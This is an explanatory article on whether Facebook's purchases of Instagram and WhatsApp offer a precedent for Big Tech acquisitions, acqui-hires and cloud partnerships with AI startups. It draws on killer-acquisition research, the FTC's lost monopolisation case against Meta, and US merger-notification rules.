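# Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp as a precedent for AI acquisitions

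## The two purchases and the theory of killer acquisitions

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe examined the deals and let them go ahead. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to undo both. The two deals are the standard example for people who fear that large technology companies are buying AI startups that might have challenged them, or hiring away the startups' staff. How well the example fits depends first on what Facebook bought and what kind of harm such a purchase can do.

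### Instagram and WhatsApp when Facebook bought them

Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger launched Instagram in 2010 as an app for editing photos on a phone and sharing them with followers. When Facebook agreed to buy it in April 2012, Instagram had just over a dozen employees and about 35 million users. In the United States, it had about 3.9 million monthly users, compared with about 159 million for Facebook. The US District Court for the District of Columbia listed these figures among the undisputed facts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), before the case went to trial. Instagram had no revenue, but its product had been built for the phone from the start, when, according to the FTC, Facebook was struggling to move its own service from desktop to mobile.

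Facebook (2012) announced that it would buy Instagram for about $1 billion in cash and shares, but it ended up paying $715 million. The Next Web's *Final cost to Facebook to purchase Instagram* takes that sum from the company's quarterly accounts: $300 million in cash, plus 12 million shares for investors and 11 million for staff, who would receive theirs over three years. Almost all of the difference came from a lower share price. The 23 million shares would have had to be worth about $30 each for the total to reach $1 billion, but they were worth about $18 by the end.

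WhatsApp was older and far larger than Instagram. Brian Acton and Jan Koum launched it in September 2009 to let people with different makes of phone message each other over the internet instead of the telephone network. Android users paid $0.99 a year; iPhone users paid a dollar once, until WhatsApp dropped that charge in July 2013. Registered users rose from 17 million in March 2011 to 320 million in April 2013. Few of them were in the United States, where the court recorded 6.9 million monthly users that April. The court put WhatsApp's reach at 9% of American smartphone users, compared with 99% of Spanish ones. The company had about 55 employees and took in roughly $10 million in 2013.

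In February 2014 Facebook said it would pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, $16 billion as the purchase price and $3 billion to WhatsApp's employees, including its founders. By the time the deal closed in October, a rise in Facebook's shares had lifted the total to nearly $22 billion. Subscription fees cannot explain that price, and the two sides in the FTC's later lawsuit gave different reasons for it. Meta said it wanted new users, and that owning WhatsApp would make it harder for the makers of phone operating systems to shut out its apps. The FTC said Facebook's own Messenger was struggling against WhatsApp, and that Facebook feared WhatsApp would become a social network.

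### What the authorities decided

Merger control is the set of rules that lets authorities review mergers and block or undo them. In the United States, the parties to a large deal must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before they complete it. Facebook notified the Instagram deal in April 2012. The FTC reviewed it for more than four months and requested additional documents, a step that the court called rare. The FTC (2012) then voted 5 to 0 to close the investigation "without taking any action", and gave no reasons. It told both companies by letter that closing the case was not a finding that no violation had occurred, according to the AFP report *US clears Facebook deal for Instagram* (2012). Facebook notified the WhatsApp deal on 13 March 2014, and within a month the press reported that the FTC had closed that investigation, again without publishing an analysis of competition.

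So the American record contains the two decisions but not the reasoning behind them. Meta has emphasized that the FTC approved purchases it later challenged, but the published documents don't show whether the agency in 2012 considered Instagram as a future rival and dismissed the idea, or hardly considered it.

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's first-stage merger reviewer, published its reasoning when it closed *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012) that August. It looked at Instagram mainly as a photo app. It found that other camera and photo apps put more pressure on Instagram than Facebook's newly released camera app did, and it saw little evidence that Instagram was well placed to compete with Facebook for advertising in the near future.

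WhatsApp's European turnover in 2013 was too small to bring the deal under the EU's merger rules, according to the legal commentary *The European Commission unconditionally clears the Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2015), but the companies themselves asked the European Commission to review it. A turnover test catches companies that already earn money, and WhatsApp charged its hundreds of millions of users almost nothing.

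The European Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp on 3 October 2014, at the end of its short first-stage review. The Commission's *Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook* (2014) covers the three markets it examined. In messaging, it accepted that network effects (a service is worth more to each user the more other people use it) could protect a large firm from newcomers. It thought them weak here because apps were fairly easy to launch, market positions changed often, and many people kept WhatsApp and Messenger on the same phone. In online advertising, where WhatsApp sold nothing, it found that enough other companies held useful data and sold targeted ads. In social networking, some outside parties told the Commission that WhatsApp already competed with Facebook as a social network. The Commission answered that the two were "if anything, distant competitors",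 and that many WhatsApp users were on Facebook anyway.

That last exchange is the closest any of the published decisions came to the later complaint, and the Commission settled it by comparing the two services as they stood in 2014. Facebook had wrongly told the Commission that the company could not reliably match Facebook users' accounts with those of WhatsApp users. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) records that matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered the case in which matching was possible and had reached the same result.

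### Buying a product in order to stop it

In a killer acquisition, a firm buys a young company to shut down a product that threatens its own. The term comes from *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), a study of the pharmaceutical industry. One of its examples is Questcor, an American company with a monopoly on a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other serious conditions. In 2013, Questcor bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and then did not develop it.

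The theory of killer acquisitions combines two older ideas in economics. A firm that already sells a product often has more to lose from a startup's success than the startup has to gain, because competition reduces the profits the two could earn together. This efficiency effect gives the incumbent a reason to buy the startup. The incumbent also gains less from a new substitute than a newcomer would, because some of the new sales would replace its own. This replacement effect gives it a reason to leave the startup's product unfinished.

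In the formal model, a project costs k to finish and succeeds with probability ρ. If the owner abandons it, what remains sells for L. The owner continues if ρΔ − k is at least L, where Δ is the extra profit that owner would earn from success. Overlap with the incumbent's existing product makes Δ smaller for the incumbent than for the startup. Unless the incumbent is much better at development, there is a range of costs at which the startup would continue but the incumbent would stop, and killer acquisitions happen within that range.

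Suppose an incumbent earns 100, and a startup must spend 2 more to finish a product that has a 10% chance of success. If the product succeeds and the startup stays independent, the two firms compete and each earns 40. The startup's expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 2 = 2, so it will finish the product if it isn't bought. The incumbent's expected loss is then 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6. Both firms therefore benefit from a sale at any price between 2 and 6.

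Suppose instead that owning both products would earn the incumbent 105. Finishing the second one is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 2 = −1.5, so the incumbent shelves it. Even after paying perhaps 4 for the startup, the incumbent comes out ahead. Customers lose a one-in-ten chance of a second product from a competing firm. Because nine in ten such startups would have failed anyway, the loss is very hard to see afterwards in any single case.

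### The evidence from drug development

Cunningham and colleagues chose to study drugs because commercial databases follow each project by name, even when its owner changes. They tracked 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% belonged to a company that another firm later bought. They counted a purchase as overlapping when the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease by the same biological mechanism. Nearly a quarter of the purchased projects met this definition. They then checked each year whether each project showed any sign of continuing development.

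The yearly chance of development activity was 17.5% after a purchase without overlap and 13.4% after one with overlap, which is 23.4% lower. The two groups had looked alike before the purchases, so the buyers had not simply picked up projects that were already slowing down. Most of the difference came from projects that showed no activity at all after the purchase. It was also concentrated where few competing drugs were on the market, as one would expect if the buyers were protecting profits, because an incumbent that already has many rivals has less to lose from one more.

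A buyer might also drop a product because it wanted something else from the company. Abandoning the product is almost normal in an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to hire a startup's staff. In AI, such deals often combine mass hiring with a licence to the startup's technology, and the startup continues to exist. Cunningham and colleagues used patent records to test whether staffing explained the pharmaceutical acquisitions. Only 22% of the inventors at the purchased firms went on to work for the buyer, and those who did filed fewer patents than before. That is good evidence against the staffing explanation in pharmaceuticals, but it does not carry over to software, where the people are often worth more than the product.

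The study's best-known figure, that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were killers, is inferred from these averages, not from classifying each deal. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the average would fall from 17.5% to 13.4% if 23.4% of overlapping purchases were pure killers, with no chance of further development, and the others went on as normal. Overlapping purchases made up 22.7% of the total, so killers would make up 5.3% of all acquisitions, or about 46 deals a year. Using the 19.9% rate for projects that were never sold as the benchmark gives 7.4%, or 63 deals a year. They regard this as a lower bound, since some buyers may continue a project for a while before ending it and some overlapping buyers are better developers. But the estimate still assumes that the whole shortfall was intentional.

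Some of the strongest evidence of intent comes from deal sizes. US law exempts smaller deals from advance notification, and in this industry purchases under about $200 million (a figure that rises each year) could usually go through without it. Only overlapping purchases bunch just below this threshold. Of the projects in deals up to 5% under the threshold, 1.8% eventually reached the market and 94.6% had been discontinued by 2017. For deals up to 5% over it, the figures were 9.1% and 83.3%. Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference when they repeated the comparison around an invented threshold of $150 million.

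Unlike these quiet deals, both of Facebook's purchases went through FTC review and made headlines. Cunningham and colleagues consider technology companies worth investigating but harder to study than drug companies, because patents protect software less well, staff matter more and data are scarcer. Even for drugs, they draw no conclusion about the overall effect on welfare, since the hope of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start companies.

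### Removing a rival and keeping its product

If owning both products in the invented example would earn the incumbent 160 instead of 105, finishing the second is worth 0.1 × 60 − 2 = 4, so the incumbent develops it. The break-even point is 120, where the expected extra profit just covers the development cost. Customers keep their one-in-ten chance of a new product, but they lose the competition between the two products because one owner now decides the price and quality of both.

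Cunningham and colleagues call this case "acquire to continue", and the buyer gains from softer competition in their model too. A figure as high as 160 depends on the product being worth more to the incumbent (60) than to the startup (40), perhaps because the incumbent has an advertising business to attach to it. Cunningham and colleagues assume the reverse for substitutes and represent the buyer's strengths as a higher chance of success.

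Instagram fits this second version. When Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg announced the deal, he promised to build and grow Instagram independently. Its independence is debatable, but Facebook did grow it, adding private messages, live video, disappearing Stories and the short videos called Reels. WhatsApp survived as well. Meta (2024) points out that it dropped WhatsApp's subscription fee and added voice calls, video calls and end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The motive to kill a half-finished drug depends on the buyer saving the high cost of further development, but Instagram in 2012 was already a working app with tens of millions of users. In the strict sense, then, neither Instagram nor WhatsApp was a killer acquisition.

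The FTC instead claimed, in the suit it lost at trial in November 2025, that Facebook had kept a monopoly by buying its upstart rivals rather than outcompeting them, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised it in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). On this view, Instagram was a nascent competitor, meaning a young firm that is not yet a serious rival but might become one. In the case of WhatsApp, the FTC claimed that Facebook feared a messaging service would first add social-networking features and then become a rival, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025).

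Nothing Facebook did for either app after buying it directly answers this charge, because a product can flourish under an owner it would otherwise have competed with. The charge is also much harder to prove. When a buyer shelves a drug, the project's record stops, and researchers can count it. Instagram kept gaining users and features, so finding the harm requires comparing it with an independent Instagram that never existed. Lawyers and economists call this hypothetical the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the deal. The FTC looked for evidence of it partly in emails that Facebook's executives wrote at the time.

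## The case that AI deals repeat what Facebook did

People who think AI deals repeat Facebook's purchases start from the messages that Facebook's executives sent each other at the time. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2021) includes many of them. In the best known, a June 2008 email, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

The FTC has pursued its case against Facebook under presidents of both parties. It first sued in December 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. After a judge dismissed that complaint, the agency filed a new one in August 2021 under Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies, according to Axios' *FTC accuses Facebook of "buy or bury" scheme in new antitrust complaint* (2021). The FTC lost at trial during Trump's second term and appealed, still arguing that Meta kept its position by "buying its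 most significant competitive threats".

### What Facebook's executives wrote about Instagram

In September 2011, while Facebook's own photo app was running late, Zuckerberg told colleagues that Instagram had become "a large and viable competitor to us on mobile photos". He feared that within a few years Instagram, alone or under Google's ownership, would copy Facebook's other features. In February 2012 he asked David Ebersman, the chief financial officer, how much Facebook should pay for small companies such as Instagram, whose networks could become "very disruptive to us".

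Ebersman thought that removing a startup was a poor reason to buy it, because another would replace it. Zuckerberg disagreed, writing that there were only so many "social mechanics" to invent and that network effects made the winner at any one of them hard to displace. By social mechanics he meant ways for people to interact, such as sharing photos. He wrote that "what we're really buying is time", and proposed to keep Instagram running while Facebook built Instagram's ideas into its own product over the next year or two. A newcomer with a similar product would then struggle to attract users.

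This plan helps explain why Facebook kept Instagram running. Zuckerberg wrote that someone might still build something better, but that this would be harder "as long as Instagram keeps running as a product".

The famous phrase "neutralize a competitor" needs careful attribution because the FTC and the states present it differently. Zuckerberg told Ebersman that his motive was a combination of "(1) and (3)", and the FTC explained in brackets that (1) meant neutralizing a potential competitor. The State of New Jersey's *Facebook Complaint*, from a parallel lawsuit by US states, attributes the words "neutralize a competitor" to Zuckerberg himself.

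On the day Facebook announced the Instagram deal, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to a colleague, "One thing about startups though is you can often acquire them." Two weeks later he listed Facebook's own mobile photo app among the projects it could scale back or cancel. Facebook updated the app only twice before withdrawing it in 2014. If the purchase ended a product, it was this app, which appears to be the camera app that Britain's Office of Fair Trading compared with Instagram in 2012. Facebook also limited its promotion of Instagram until it could measure the effect on its main service. Instagram's co-founder Kevin Systrom complained about this in November 2012.

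The messages are good evidence of why Facebook bought Instagram, but weaker evidence that Instagram would have become a full rival. Some of the FTC's material from Instagram's side does support this. Its founders told investors in May 2011 that they planned "a complete social networking service", and in April 2012 they expected to reach 100 million users by the end of the year. Facebook's fear was therefore reasonable, but many startups with such plans fail.

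### WhatsApp and the meaning of "buy or bury"

The FTC did not count messaging as social networking, so its case on WhatsApp depended on what the app might become. Zuckerberg wrote in April 2012 that messaging apps were using messages "as a springboard to build more general mobile social networks". That month he also admitted that WhatsApp was a better product than Facebook's Messenger and said he would pay $1 billion for it. On the day Facebook announced the purchase in 2014, one of its managers wrote that the deal had probably stopped the only company that could have become "the next FB purely on mobile".

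These messages are about what Facebook's staff thought a messaging app could become, not what WhatsApp itself planned, so the theory is more speculative than the one about Instagram.

The "bury" part of the FTC's phrase refers to Facebook's treatment of outside developers. In 2007 Facebook opened its platform to them and promised competing apps a level playing field. The FTC alleged that Facebook later withheld important connections to the platform from developers who competed with its core services or helped potential rivals grow. The court did not let this claim go to trial, because Facebook had dropped the policies in 2018.

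Some of Facebook's smaller purchases look more like killer acquisitions. Octazen made software that let new apps import a user's contacts. Before Facebook bought it in 2010, a Facebook executive suggested that for a few million dollars "we could slow some competitors down for a quarter or so". Facebook cut off Octazen's other customers immediately after the purchase. In 2012 it bought Glancee, an app for meeting people nearby, and closed it at once. It did much the same in 2016 with EyeGroove, a music-video app that had also interested Snapchat.

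### Early reviews and late lawsuits

Critics see a timing problem in this history. In 2012, regulators had to judge Instagram by what it might become. Once its importance was obvious, the FTC had to prove what would have happened without the deal, and it lost at trial more than thirteen years after the purchase. The same court had dismissed the states' suit in 2021 because they had waited too long.

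*Nascent Competitors* (2020), by the law professors Scott Hemphill and Tim Wu, argues that enforcers should act against an incumbent that buys a serious but unproven threat, even if nobody can be sure how important the startup would have been. A small chance of displacing a monopolist may be worth protecting if success would benefit enough people. Hemphill and Wu give special weight to what the buyer's internal messages and later conduct reveal about its plan. They also accept that enforcers must sometimes act after a deal, when new evidence comes out. They would apply this approach only to the firms most threatened by a startup, so that founders could still sell to other buyers.

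*Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 250 Google acquisitions, of which the European Commission has reviewed four since 2004. The Commission never reviewed the 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the British company that went on to develop Google's Gemini models. One reason is that the EU's thresholds for review depend on turnover, the same problem that arose with WhatsApp. The lack of a review does not show, however, that DeepMind would have done as well, or become a rival to Google, on its own.

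The DoubleClick case is stronger evidence, because the European Commission wrote down its predictions. When it approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising-technology company, in 2008, it reasoned that Google lacked the market power to shut out competitors and probably lacked the incentive too. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. Blankertz and colleagues dismiss "killer acquisition" as a new label for an old problem. They worry more about vertical mergers, between companies at different stages of a supply chain, which they think reviewers approve too easily.

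### Licences and hiring in place of purchases

Many of the AI deals that critics compare with Facebook's are acqui-hires, in which a company hires a startup's staff without buying the startup. *Acquihires in the Spotlight* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta among the companies that have done this. Four of the best-known deals pair the hiring with a licence. In a fifth, Meta bought part of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

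| Deal | What the large company obtained | What remained | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Non-exclusive licence; chief executive David Luan and part of the team | Adept, with a smaller staff | Not disclosed |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Non-exclusive licence; founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas and some researchers | Character.AI and its chatbot service | About $2.7 billion |
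| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | 49% of the shares, without votes; chief executive Alexandr Wang and some staff | Scale AI, under a new chief executive | About $14.3 billion |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Non-exclusive licence; chief executive Varun Mohan and some engineers | Windsurf, which another startup, Cognition, soon bought | About $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Non-exclusive licence; founder Jonathan Ross and other executives | Groq, still operating | $17 billion or $20 billion |

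Facebook had to buy Instagram because the threat came from the app and its users. A young AI company's promise may depend mostly on a few researchers and their methods, and a larger company can take both without buying the company. The Windsurf deal also resembles Facebook's purchases in that a rival was a possible buyer. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, before Google made its deal, and Facebook's executives had worried that Google might acquire Instagram and WhatsApp.

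In July 2024 the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch urged the FTC and the US Department of Justice (DOJ) to investigate such deals. Mark Meador, a Republican member of the FTC, has since described the danger as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor", according to an alert by the law firm WilmerHale on Mondaq. He cited a report that firms may hire talented people mainly to keep them from rivals. That could happen, but it doesn't describe the best-known hires well. Google made Shazeer a leader of its Gemini models, and Meta put Wang in charge of its AI work.

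### How a deal can avoid advance notice

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government of large deals and to wait before completing them. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Every reported price in the table is far above that.

What keeps such deals outside the rules is their form. The Act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations. Suppose that a large company pays $2 billion to license a startup's technology and hires fifty of its engineers:

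1. The large company buys no shares in the startup, so it acquires no votes and no control.
2. The engineers resign and sign new employment contracts. They are not assets that the startup can sell.
3. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, because the startup gives up the use of its own technology. Under a non-exclusive licence the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others, so lawyers usually treat the licence as an ordinary contract.
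4. None of the $2 billion then counts towards the threshold, and nobody has to notify the authorities or wait.

Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in non-voting shares. Such shares generally fall outside the merger notice rules, however large the stake.

The drug companies in Cunningham and colleagues' study seem to have avoided the antitrust agencies' notice by keeping purchases of firms with overlapping drugs just below the size at which deals must be reported. A company that licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff can avoid notice whatever the price. The agencies can still investigate and challenge a deal that nobody had to report, as the WilmerHale lawyers point out on Mondaq, but they may not hear of it until the founders have moved to their new employer.

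FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were "not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He blamed aggressive enforcement under President Biden for pushing companies into these deals, Asianet Newsable reported. If he is right, some of them would otherwise have been ordinary takeovers, and their form is evidence that the companies wanted to avoid a long review, but not that they wanted to remove a rival. By June, Ferguson had told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting acqui-hires before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

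Fortes (2026) reported in March, in *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires*, that a federal court had struck down a revised version of the reporting rules and that the older rules apply again during the appeal. Ferguson raised acqui-hires again when the FTC asked the public for comments on the rules.

### Partnerships with the cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent AI developers, stayed independent and took investment from companies that rent out computing power. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines three of these arrangements up to September 2024, using contracts and documents the companies had to hand over. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three investors also develop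 their own AI models.

FTC staff found that the investors received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also obtained exclusive or preferential treatment, consultation rights, and ways to influence the developer, such as board seats. The agreements left open the possibility of the investor later buying the developer outright.

The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company invests $4 billion on condition that the developer spends $3 billion on its cloud services. The developer gets the computing power it needs, but it can't spend that $3 billion with a competing cloud company. The investor gets most of its cash back as sales, though it has to pay to provide the service. FTC staff warned that such commitments, and the technical work of moving elsewhere, could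 make it harder for a developer to change suppliers.

According to the study, the investors could also see sensitive information, including the developers' finances and figures on customer use and revenue. Facebook got comparable information about other companies by buying Onavo in 2013. Onavo's software tracked what people did on their phones, and Facebook used it to see which apps were growing fast enough to be worth buying. WhatsApp was one of the targets it identified this way, according to the FTC. A cloud company can learn similar things about an AI developer through an ordinary contract.

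FTC staff did not conclude that any of this was illegal. Ferguson, then a commissioner, and his colleague Melissa Holyoak agreed with only part of the study, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). The partnerships also resemble the Instagram deal less than the acqui-hires do, because both developers kept their own leadership and kept selling their own models.

### Nvidia, Groq and Hugging Face

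Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq designs chips for running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives. Soon afterwards the DOJ opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid merger review, and it has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters, in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), attributes these details to two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times. It puts the price at $17 billion, but Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, gives $20 billion.

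Nvidia replied that the Groq story was an example of "the American system working as designed", promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, objects that this defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose that structure. She also says the DOJ may struggle because the licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so enforcers would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though control never formally changed hands. She adds that Nvidia's points could all be true and Groq could still be unable to compete as it did before.

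US rules require enforcers to disregard a structure that companies adopted to avoid giving notice and to look at the substance of the deal. Nvidia's purpose therefore matters, as Facebook's did, and internal messages could again be important evidence. The consequences would be milder than those Facebook faced, since the DOJ could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the transaction, Reuters reported.

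Nvidia has apparently not shelved Groq's technology. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, DOJ officials are asking whether Nvidia offers customers more of its scarce chips if they also buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it does, Groq's case is closer to Instagram's than to that of a drug whose buyer abandons it.

Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition, which the authorities can examine before it closes. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that it hosts more than three million models and has over 18 million users. Nvidia announced the deal on 3 September 2026 at about $12.9 billion, with $11.9 billion for shareholders and up to $1 billion in shares to keep employees.

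Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is the kind of vertical merger that worries Blankertz and colleagues, since Hugging Face is not a rival chipmaker. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the DOJ wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against competitors. Nvidia could, for example, make models easier to find or run if they suit its own chips. The closest parallel in Facebook's history is its treatment of outside developers. Facebook welcomed them with a promise of equal access and later, according to the FTC, cut them off if they competed with it. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to let it work with other companies' chips and clouds. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. As of 29 October 2026, the DOJ had not publicly announced a second request, the demand for further documents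 that begins an in-depth merger review.

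## The case that the Facebook purchases are a poor guide to AI deals

People who reject the comparison note that Instagram and WhatsApp gained users and features under Facebook, and that within a few years a new rival, TikTok, was drawing large amounts of users' time away from Facebook's apps. They add that investors fund startups partly in the hope of selling them. If these critics are right, a large company can buy a promising rival without ending competition, and blocking similar AI deals might do more harm than allowing them.

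The best evidence for this view comes from the FTC's lawsuit. Chief Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of testimony in spring 2025, without a jury, and ruled for Meta on 18 November. His reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

### What the FTC had to prove

Having a monopoly is not illegal in the United States, so under Section 2 of the Sherman Act the FTC had to prove both that Meta held monopoly power and that it had gained or kept that power by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. Monopoly power is the ability to hold prices well above, or quality well below, what competition would allow. The purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp were relevant to how Meta kept its power, a question Boasberg never reached because he found that Meta had no monopoly.

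A plaintiff can prove monopoly power directly, by showing that a company charges more than competition would allow. The FTC pointed to Meta's high profits, its growing number of ads, and the fact that it shows more ads to people who tolerate them. Boasberg replied that high profits can also come from good technology or good management. The ads had become more relevant, and people mind them only a little. When Facebook hid all ads from a small group of users, they spent just 7% more time on it. He compared showing some people more ads than others to a cinema's student discount, which doesn't require a monopoly.

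The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group supporting Meta in the appeal, goes further and argues that Meta would not harm consumers even if it were a monopolist. A monopolist normally harms consumers by producing less in order to charge more, but one that can set a different price for each customer has no need to produce less. The group argues that this applies to Meta because it adjusts the number of ads for each user. This argument shows at most that total use of the apps need not fall. The users who see the most ads could still be worse off than they would be under competition.

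The more common way to prove monopoly power is to show that a company has a dominant share of a market that newcomers struggle to enter. This requires defining the relevant market, meaning the set of products that compete closely with one another. The FTC proposed a market for "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe, but excluded TikTok and YouTube, which it regarded as entertainment. Meta replied that people now used its apps mostly for entertainment too.

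### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

By January 2025, Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest went to short videos by strangers, which an AI system picks for each user. Boasberg traced the change partly to better phones, cheaper mobile data and better recommendation systems. Longtime users' lists of friends had also become outdated, and people had moved from public posts to private messages. TikTok, which launched in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025, built its whole service around recommended videos, and Meta copied it with Reels.

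The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because users who wanted them had nowhere else to go. Experiments at Meta suggest otherwise. Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent on Facebook barely changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, users who had it spent almost 50% more time in the app than a control group without it.

These results are good evidence that Instagram flourished under Facebook. However, time spent is an imperfect measure of what people value, and users asked in surveys for more from their friends. Boasberg found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the versions of a decade ago. He also accepted that the apps might have improved and still be worse than they would be with more competition, though he saw no easy way to prove that directly.

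### Which apps people treat as substitutes

To define a market, courts often imagine that one company controls every product in it. Suppose one company made all pencils and raised their price by 5%. If so many people switched to pens that the increase lost money, pencils and pens would belong in the same market. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether their owner could profit by making them about 5% worse, for example by adding ads, or whether too many people would spend their time elsewhere.

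No evidence measured this exactly. Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta:

1. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked how long they spent on each phone app for four weeks.
2. He then assigned them at random to a treatment group or a control group. For another four weeks, the treatment group earned $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while the control group received a fixed weekly payment.
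3. The treatment group cut their use of the app by about two-thirds, and List measured which other apps gained the time.

Excluding the phone's web browser, YouTube gained the most time from both Facebook and Instagram. Meta's other app came second in each case, and TikTok third. But a popular app would gain some time anyway, so List also compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of people's time before the payments. If TikTok had 10% of someone's time before and received 27% of the freed time, its ratio would be 2.7. A ratio well above 1 suggests that people chose the app specifically as a replacement.

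| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

TikTok and YouTube both scored higher than Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor.

Evidence from outages supported the same conclusion. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube. Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58% to 72% more time on Instagram, depending on the measure, and 10% to 12% more on Facebook. A 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018 increased time spent on Facebook by 7%.

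India's 2020 ban on TikTok shows the effects over a longer period. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose earlier use of Meta's apps had followed the same pattern. Nine months after the ban, time on Facebook was up more than 60% in India and unchanged in the comparison group. Time on Instagram was up 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group, so Indians were using it about twice as much as the comparison predicted.

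The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket that starts selling pet food. The supermarket then competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Boasberg rejected the analogy because users had begun leaving Meta's apps for TikTok before Reels existed, when friends' posts were still a much larger part of what Meta offered.

The FTC also warned of the Cellophane fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about packaging film. A monopolist may already have raised its price so far that customers are considering poor alternatives, which then look like real competitors. Boasberg thought this risk was small, partly because ads affected people's behaviour so little. The fallacy also could not explain why TikTok's users turned to Instagram when TikTok was unavailable.

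The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which wants the appeals court to set the judgment aside, objects that Boasberg relied too heavily on Meta's experiments. The experiments show convincingly that people treat TikTok as a replacement for Meta's apps, but they are weaker evidence of how many people would leave if the apps became slightly worse. Someone who used Instagram for an hour a day gave up $28 a week by not cutting back, far more than a small increase in price. Boasberg acknowledged this limitation, but the FTC had offered no measurements of its own.

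### Meta's market share and what the court left open

With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market, well below what courts accept as a monopoly. Boasberg thought it overwhelmingly clear that TikTok belonged in the market but more debatable whether YouTube did, so he also calculated the shares without YouTube. Meta then had 54% of time spent, 59% of monthly users and 62% of daily users. He held that these shares were still too low, noting that the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power at a share below 75%.

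These higher figures came from the FTC's expert, Scott Hemphill, who co-wrote *Nascent Competitors*. Hemphill had urged the FTC to investigate Meta before the agency hired him, so Boasberg doubted that he had an open mind, but still answered his arguments.

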